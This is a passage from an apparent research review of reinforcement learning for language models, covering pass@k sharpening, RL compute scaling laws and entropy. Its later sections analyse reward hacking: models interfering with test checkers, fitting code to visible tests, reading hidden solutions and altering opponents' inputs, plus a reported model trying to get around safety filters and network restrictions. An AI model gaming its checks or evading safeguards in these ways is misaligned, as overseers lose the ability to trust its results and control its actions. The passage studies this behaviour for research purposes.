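The gap was at least 41 points for all six algorithms. In Berseth's normalized form, the gaps range from 0.70 to 0.77, close to the 0.68 for Atari-5. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because both figures depend on an arbitrary cutoff and on the difficulty of the task. On MATH500, which is easier, the normalized gap for GRPO was only 0.35.

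The gap also depends on whether the model has trained on the problems. Between steps 150 and 450 of a GRPO run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, which cut the gap from 41 points to 25. On the test problems, accuracy rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%, and the gap shrank from 44 points to 41. The test scores therefore greatly understate the policy's progress toward the optimum of its training objective.

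The base model's pass@256 is a rough estimate of the reachable optimum. It would rise with more attempts, and the network may be unable to reliably solve every problem it can occasionally solve. Training might also enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't, in which case the true ceiling is higher and these gaps are underestimates. Researchers have argued about this last possibility since 2025.

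### The case that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning, an effect researchers often call sharpening. They tested several model families on mathematics, code and visual problems. Trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but their base models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

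Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. Raising the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% adds 60 points to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@256. A drop from 1% to zero on another problem lowers its pass@1 by one point but its pass@256 by 92 points.

The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

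A model with enough attempts will guess some answers correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had valid reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. These samples are small, but the coding results are also evidence against guessing, because a guessed program would almost never pass every test.

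The trained models' lower randomness doesn't fully explain the result either. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied, until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind the base model when both were given many attempts.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning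 by itself only sharpens abilities the model already has.

Two later studies provide similar evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is a weak test of what training can add, since the base model already had an average success rate of 23.5% on these problems. The same study found that much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and concludes that sustained training can bring modest but real improvements in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

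### Gains that a falling average can hide

A model whose pass@256 falls after training may still have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that the standard training method makes such losses likely. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost always include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can improve accuracy but can barely raise pass@256, and it still narrows the range of answers the model gives.

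That study counted gains and losses separately on 976 problems from benchmarks outside the training set. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After 20 passes through the training data, the trained model solved 38 of these at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are sampling noise. If training leaves the success rate on a problem unchanged and the two models together produce one correct answer, there is a 50% chance it came from the trained model. If they produce five, the chance that all five came from the trained model is only 3%. The trained model produced at least five correct answers on only 3 of the 38 gains, while the base model produced at least five on 32 of the 152 losses. The evidence for lost abilities is therefore much stronger than for new ones, at least in this run with one 7-billion-parameter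 model.

Changing which problems the model trains on gives better evidence that pass@256 need not fall. Updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The researchers then developed a method that gives most weight to these problems and skips any that the model solves in at least half its attempts. With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, although most of the differences were tiny. The largest was on AIME 2025, where the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 16. The method mainly kept pass@256 from falling, and its accuracy on single attempts was somewhat lower than that of standard training.

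*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report which problems the base model solved and the trained model lost. It distinguishes preserving rare correct answers, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. A final accuracy score combines all three, so it can't show whether a model has moved closer to a fixed limit on what it can solve or whether that limit has changed.

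### When sharpening looks like a new ability

Sharpening alone can let a model solve many-step problems that were practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 12% of the time. It can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in 1,024 attempts before, without having learned any new kind of step.

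*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of synthetic problems that were designed to require new strategies and were unlike the model's earlier training data. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model reached a full pass rate of 100% on one family. This is good evidence that training can take a model far beyond what it reliably does at the start, but it may be weak evidence about ordinary training on mixed mathematics problems, because the task was carefully staged.

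In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training could raise or lower pass@1024. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose but pass@1024 fell. When they trained a Gemma model on the same data, its pass@1024 on AIME rose. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data also reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. Large gains tended to appear where the base model rarely succeeded.

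Pass@1024 can rise sharply without the model finding a new strategy. Suppose training only makes the model use a rare strategy more often, so that it solves a problem once in 200 attempts instead of once in 10,000. Its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 99%. Conversely, if training makes that strategy rarer, the model will seem to have lost the ability to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequencies of existing strategies can move pass@k in either direction.

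The question of whether the base model could ever produce a successful answer therefore has little practical meaning. A language model normally gives every string of text some tiny probability, and as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The reachable optimum depends on whether successes are common enough for training to find and reinforce. Sharpening common successes explains most of the gains in the short runs on small models. Where successes are rare, longer or better-directed training seems able to reach solutions that a few hundred attempts by the base model would miss.

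Cheng and colleagues also compared the reasoning directly, using a language model to sort answers by their main strategy. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these were probably not new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

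## What reinforcement-learning curves say about remaining gains

Another way to estimate how much a model could still improve is to plot its score against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The score usually climbs quickly and then levels off. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this plateau is the limit of one training recipe, and that another recipe can take the same network higher.

### The S-shaped law

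Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They described the results with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

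C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R₀ is the total gain available. The rest of the formula, 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), is the share of that gain achieved so far. It equals one half when C = C_mid, whatever the value of B. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint. Increasing compute from C_mid to nine times C_mid raises the share from 50% to 90% if B = 1, but to almost 99% if B = 2. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

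Take an invented recipe with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Share of the recipe's gain | Score | Below the recipe's ceiling | Below full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.327 | 0.273 | 0.673 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| 90,000 | 90% | 0.570 | 0.030 | 0.430 |
| 990,000 | 99% | 0.597 | 0.003 | 0.403 |

After 90,000 GPU-hours, using eleven times as much compute would add only 0.027 to the score, so a developer could sensibly stop there. But the policy is still 0.43 below full reward. Khatri and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy for an objective like theirs answers every problem correctly and scores 1. In this example, the recipe's score levels off while the policy is still far from that optimum.

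### How well early fits predicted later results

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its largest run. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.645 for that run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores followed the predicted curve closely. They had similar success with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

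These were fairly easy predictions, because the curves had already begun to flatten. The fit for the largest run puts the model at 93% of its available gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. By that fit, the second half of the run added only about 0.03 to the pass rate. The Scout fit also started from about 90% of the gain. The results show that a stable run follows its fitted curve, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

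The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula fitted to the curve. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, on the same large run. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Without the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, it gave 0.74. The S-shaped law gave 0.645 both times. That was about right for this run, which leveled off near 0.65, with the model still getting more than a third of its answers wrong.

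### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings from their early tests into a recipe called ScaleRL, then varied it. The table shows some of the fitted values.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
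| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling, but the model took more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The setting with the lower ceiling would therefore look better in a short test. If the standard and large-batch runs both started at 0.30, their fitted curves would cross only at about 38,000 GPU-hours.

Some purely technical changes also moved the ceiling. During training, one program generates the answers and another updates the network, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the network's final layer reduces this mismatch. In an early version of the recipe, this change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Both runs used the same network size, problems and reward, so the ceiling of 0.52 was at least 0.09 below what that network could achieve.

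The loss function made a large difference as well. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen too far since the model generated the answer. CISPO limits the weight of such tokens but still trains on them, and it had a much higher ceiling in the early tests. Even changing DAPO's cutoff for ignoring a token changed the ceiling. How rewards were normalized made little difference, and running the two programs in parallel more efficiently mostly made training faster.

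The effects were not additive, however. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, every version's ceiling after 16,000 GPU-hours was within the 0.02 margin of error of the full recipe's. The versions differed mostly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit fix no longer mattered for the small model, although it still helped Scout. Several of the choices probably prevent the same kinds of instability, so removing one does little harm.

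A ceiling fitted to a training curve applies only if the rest of the training recipe stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably with the compute budget. A developer who adjusts these settings as the budget grows moves from one curve to another, and can keep improving performance after each curve has flattened.

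All these pass rates come from held-out problems, so they may understate progress on the training problems, as test scores did in the GRPO run described earlier. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied how many times they updated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each batch of answers. More updates raised the reward on the training problems, but average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point.

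### Runs that never reach the plateau

Many runs end before their curves flatten, which makes the ceiling very hard to estimate. A second invented recipe also starts at 0.30 and has B = 1, like the one above, but has a ceiling of 0.90 and a C_mid of 20,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first recipe scores 0.350 and the second 0.355, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 90,000 GPU-hours, they score 0.57 and 0.79.

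Researchers working with shorter runs therefore often use a simpler law with no ceiling:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula gives a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and this line closely matches the middle of the S. It fails at high enough compute, where it predicts scores above 1.

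In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 runs. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, where the two laws were almost indistinguishable, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off, as the S-shaped law predicted. The first 200 steps had not clearly indicated either outcome. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

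The researchers offer a theoretical reason for the similarity. They prove that, in a simplified model with one training prompt, both laws closely approximate the true curve over a limited stretch of training. The error stays below 1% while the model's chance of choosing a valid strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. So a good fit is weak evidence for either law, and is little help in judging whether a ceiling is near.

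The same problem arises with commercial models. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model, announced in April 2026, rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. This suggests that Muse Spark had not plateaued on its training problems, but it doesn't show how much further the trend would have continued.

### What pretraining predicts

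The starting model also affects how much reinforcement learning can add. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) because they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

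Shen and colleagues used the log-linear law because most of the runs covered only the unsaturated part of the curve. They had enough data to fit the S-shaped law reliably for only one model size, 20 million parameters. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts moves in unfamiliar human games, closely predicted a model's score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two strengthened from −0.93 at the lowest reinforcement learning compute to −0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more data also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

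A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. Shen and colleagues saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same further training. The versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. The experiment covered a single model family, so it is early evidence that the chess results carry over to text.

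For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the estimated ceiling also depended on pretraining loss. With lower pretraining loss, the model levels off closer to a perfect score on the puzzles. Since a perfect score is the same for every model, this is another reason not to equate a plateau with the optimum of the objective.

More reinforcement learning can also strengthen mistakes. On easy puzzles, it mostly made the models more likely to play correct moves they already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves the models already preferred. This may be why reinforcement learning did little to improve the larger models' pass@16.

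### A ceiling from falling entropy

Another attempt to predict the ceiling uses entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the policy puts all its probability on one token, its entropy H is 0. If it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, H is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and e^H is 2. So e^H is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between.

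Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. In every run, entropy fell sharply toward zero while accuracy rose and leveled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A simple formula fitted the relation between them:

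R = −a × e^H + b

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the score is 0.34 when entropy is 0.6 nats and 0.43 when it is 0.3 nats. Entropy can't fall below zero, where e^H is 1, so the highest possible score is b − a, or 0.50.

Training lowers entropy when it reinforces an answer the policy already favors, because this concentrates the policy's choices further. Reinforcing a rare answer has the opposite effect. Cui and colleagues found that training tended to reinforce high-probability tokens, so entropy kept falling.

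After fitting the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. The predictions used the entropy the models actually reached, so they tested the relation between entropy and accuracy, not any prediction of how fast entropy would fall.

Three training algorithms also gave the same values of a and b. This need not contradict the finding that the recipe can change the ceiling, because those algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate whether an answer is better than expected. Khatri and colleagues also found that such choices mattered little. In their experiments, the loss function, numerical precision, batch size and answer length changed the ceiling more.

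It is more doubtful that b − a is a hard limit. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other can give a smooth curve even if neither controls the other. The objective also does not require zero entropy, since a policy that gives varied correct answers still earns the full reward. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy and earns nothing.

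Jin and colleagues tested the limit by adding an entropy bonus whenever their model's entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, then recovered and stayed near that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and surpassed the accuracy of a model whose entropy had collapsed. If the formula had still held, a model at its starting entropy could not have improved. Cui and colleagues had claimed the relation only for runs without such interventions and warned that it might not be universal. Their curve may therefore describe ordinary runs accurately without setting a limit on what training can achieve.

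Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy during training. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, these should all be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark but +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and it was between −0.15 and +0.09 on four of the five mathematics benchmarks.

In the ScaleRL experiments, entropy followed nearly the same path with batches of 768 and 2,048, but the larger batches gave much better results on other benchmarks. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found with models from three families that lowering entropy doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), mathematics performance was worst when entropy collapsed or grew too large. Verma reports that some low-entropy runs were still improving and advises developers to read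 entropy alongside validation scores. Near-zero entropy can warn that a run has stopped exploring, but it does not show how close the policy is to the optimum.

### How much compute frontier developers use

Among leading models, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025, has the clearest public figure for reinforcement learning compute. It used 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how developers divide their compute now.

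The increases do not show what share of compute went to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, as Khatri and colleagues note. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise that to 10%, assuming the same pretraining budget, while a starting figure of 5% would rise to 50%.

In the chess experiments, the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A fitted extrapolation put the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. If large language models follow the same trend, R1-Zero's developers could have gained by shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the chess models were thousands of times smaller and learned a much narrower task, so these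 percentages may not transfer.

Even an exact share would not show how much improvement was left. The largest ScaleRL run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on newer processors, and reached 98% of its estimated gain. R1-Zero was a far larger model with different training data, so a similar number of hours could put it at a very different point on its own curve. To estimate R1-Zero's remaining gains, an outsider would need its scores throughout training and a run long enough to show where they leveled off.

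## What reward hacking rates reveal about distance from the optimum

Reward hacking gives a more direct clue to how much reward a policy is missing than training curves, which only show when a training recipe has levelled off. When a task has a flaw that guarantees a full score, researchers know at least one way to earn the maximum reward and can count how often a policy uses it. A policy that rarely uses it seems to be passing up reward. Published hacking rates range from 0% to over 90%, but most measure something other than distance from the optimum.

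### From a hacking rate to lost reward

Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time, an exploit always succeeds, and either kind of success earns a reward of 1. A policy uses the exploit in 14% of its attempts. Its expected reward is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.60 = 0.656. Always using the exploit would earn 1, so the policy forgoes 0.86 × 0.40 = 0.344. In general,

lost reward = (1 − h) × (1 − s)

where h is the hacking rate and s is the success rate of honest attempts. If the exploit works only with probability e, the second factor becomes e − s. When e is lower than s, the exploit isn't worth using.

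The formula assumes that the policy hacks equally often on easy and hard tasks. Suppose instead that honest work always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and never on the other 40. A policy that hacks on 14 of the hard tasks falls only 0.26 short of the full reward, and one that hacks on all 40 earns the full reward with a hacking rate of 40%.

A policy can also be at the optimum with a low hacking rate, because full reward does not always require the exploit. The calculation holds the model's honest skill fixed, but a policy that solved every task honestly would also earn a reward of 1. When the KL penalty is very small, the optimal policy keeps exploits and honest successes in the same ratio as the reference policy, because both earn the same reward. If the reference policy exploits 1% of the time and its honest attempts at each task succeed 60% of the time, that ratio is 1 to 59.4, so the optimal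 policy exploits only 1.7% of the time.

Whether an unused exploit means lost reward also depends on how the model was trained. If training never included the exploit, or penalized it, a low hacking rate is not evidence that training fell short of the optimum. The model may not have learned that the exploit exists. In a test of a finished model, the score may never have been the model's reward, in which case leaving an exploit unused would not reduce reward under the training objective. These problems are smallest during training, when the score and the reward are the same number.

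### Hacking during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to pass tests with three known flaws. They used a more complete set of tests as the gold reward, and counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but less than 10% on the complete ones. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. By the end of training, about 65% of answers were hacks.

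This policy didn't hack in 35% of its attempts, but its pass rate was only 14 points below the maximum. By the formula, the attempts that weren't hacks must have passed the flawed tests about 60% of the time. Even when every exploit earned reward, counting unused exploits would have made the policy look much further from the optimum than it was.

The hacking rate was also low for most of the run, and first reached 25% or more on two consecutive checks at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues looked for earlier signs by showing the model a fixed set of hacks at many points in training. They asked it whether each answer solved the task, whether it would pass the flawed tests, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. The model became good at judging correctness around step 27, at predicting whether answers would pass the tests around step 47, and at explaining the flaws around step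 103. By step 124, it could do all three for 35% of the hacks, about 40 steps before frequent hacking began.

This score predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Twenty steps later, versions of the model that had hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but had a high score were hacking in 37%, while versions that had hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score were hacking in only 25%. How far in advance the score signals hacking depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, although they report the same order of events with nearby values. The experiments covered only coding tasks with flaws known in advance.

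*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) reports on 325 training runs with smaller Qwen3 models and two known loopholes in coding tasks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

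Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or some other result for each problem. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unfamiliar recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were typically off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. They also used the simulator to find orderings of the same problems that let the model train almost twice as long before hacking took over.

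The unregularized optimum does not depend on the order in which a model sees the problems. Two runs can therefore have the same reward, optimum and number of steps but very different hacking rates. Part of the difference is due to chance, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it.

### Finished models in tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 took shortcuts on tasks they could also complete honestly. The tasks included cleaning data, searching through logs and speeding up programs. Typical shortcuts were skipping a required step, using information left over from grading, or interfering with the measurement. The table gives some of the results, published in May 2026. The hard versions took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

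| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had a higher reward hacking rate in all four families of tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' rates do not overlap (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero).

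This fits the idea that reinforcement learning moves a model toward whatever scores highest, including exploits. But Thaman stresses that the comparison is observational, since the two models differ in their whole post-training process. R1-Zero also skipped the imitation stage that might have taught it to respect a task's rules.

The same pattern appeared at other companies. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a much higher rate than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.6%) had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.8%). The pattern is less clear for Anthropic's models. Thaman contrasts Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (zero), but Sonnet 4.5 is newer, so the difference might just mean that Anthropic improved its training in between.

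*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison, testing three Qwen models at successive stages of training. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, rose from 3% after an imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning. The model had learned to interfere with the checker in training, but on HumanEval it tailored its answers to the visible tests. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught it a general tendency to exploit scores. The 17% doesn't measure how close the model came to the optimum of its training objective, because its reinforcement learning used different tasks.

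Thaman's hacking rates also can't be converted directly into lost reward. The benchmark recomputes the correct answers where the model can't access them, so an invented result that passes the visible check can fail the final one. Under that stricter score, an exploit may earn less reward than honest work. Even if every exploit did earn reward, hacking rates would be a poor way to rank the models by lost reward. With overall success rates in place of s, the formula gives a loss of 0.16 for R1-Zero and 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no detected hacks, would then be slightly closer to the optimum because it did more of the work correctly.

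Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the flaws themselves so that software could reliably detect their use. Their May 2026 benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has 21 games and four kinds of flaw: a hidden copy of the solution, a bug in the game, access to the opponent's instructions, and a way to alter what the opponent reads. Average hacking rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each trial had three games and counted as hacked if the model hacked any of them, so the rate per game could be as low as a third of these figures.

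The models' hacking rates varied greatly from one flaw to another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but tried to alter what the opponent read in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate was zero for three of the flaws and 40% for the fourth, the bug, so testing only the other three would have revealed no hacking.

The trials with hidden solutions closely resemble the invented case at the start of this section. On average, models used the solutions in 12.7% of trials and won 61% of the games in which they didn't hack. If reading the solution guarantees a win, the formula gives a loss of about 0.34. But the models were probably never rewarded for winning these games in training, and some may not have known about the hidden file.

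Other experiments by Roth and colleagues suggest that hacking rates depend partly on whether models know of an exploit. The researchers had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. When a model hacked, its first hack often came only after several games, and it almost always hacked again afterwards. Two of the five models never hacked in this setting. A model that hasn't found an exploit still earns less reward than the unregularized optimum, but because of poor exploration rather than reluctance to cheat.

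Most models also hacked more as the games got harder. That fits the formula, in which the gain from an exploit is 1 − s and so grows as honest success becomes less likely. But a policy that only maximized the score would use a known exploit whenever honest play might fail, even on fairly easy games. A gradual rise suggests either that the models weigh the score against other things or that they start looking for exploits only when they are losing.

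### How instructions change the rate

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, and told models to follow the descriptions. A model can therefore pass only by hacking. The honest success rate s is zero, so the lost reward is 1 − h, where h is the hacking rate. If passing the tests were the model's training objective, the benchmark would directly measure the model's distance from the optimum.

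GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The formula therefore gives a loss of 0.24 on SWE-bench and 0.97 on LiveCodeBench.

The wording of the instructions made an even larger difference. On a second version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with loose instructions, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and report any flawed tests. On similarly altered SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

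GPT-5's parameters were the same throughout, so these differences can't come from stronger or weaker training. They may instead reflect what the training rewarded. If developers reward passing tests but penalize disobeying explicit instructions, a policy very close to the optimum could cheat under the loose wording but not under the strict wording.

Roth and colleagues found that instructions had a weaker effect in their games. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models, but hacking still occurred. Raising the stakes, even by telling a model that its existence depended on winning, made little difference. Claude and Gemini models hacked less under greater pressure.

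Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give hacking rates on impossible coding tasks with and without an instruction not to hack. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, and from All Things How, a technology site that reported on the Claude Opus 4.7 card.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to hack |
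|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 hacked as often as Opus 4.6, but with it, Opus 4.7 hacked only a third as often. The newer model seems to be better at following the instruction but no less likely to hack by default.

On impossible computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's hacking rate was 13.3% without the instruction and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction, at 31.6% compared with 24.0% without it. Anthropic measured these rates on separate test tasks, so they do not show how often the models hacked during training.

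### Hacking in ordinary use

Reward hacking rates can look far lower in use than in tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, internal monitoring found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain improper access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

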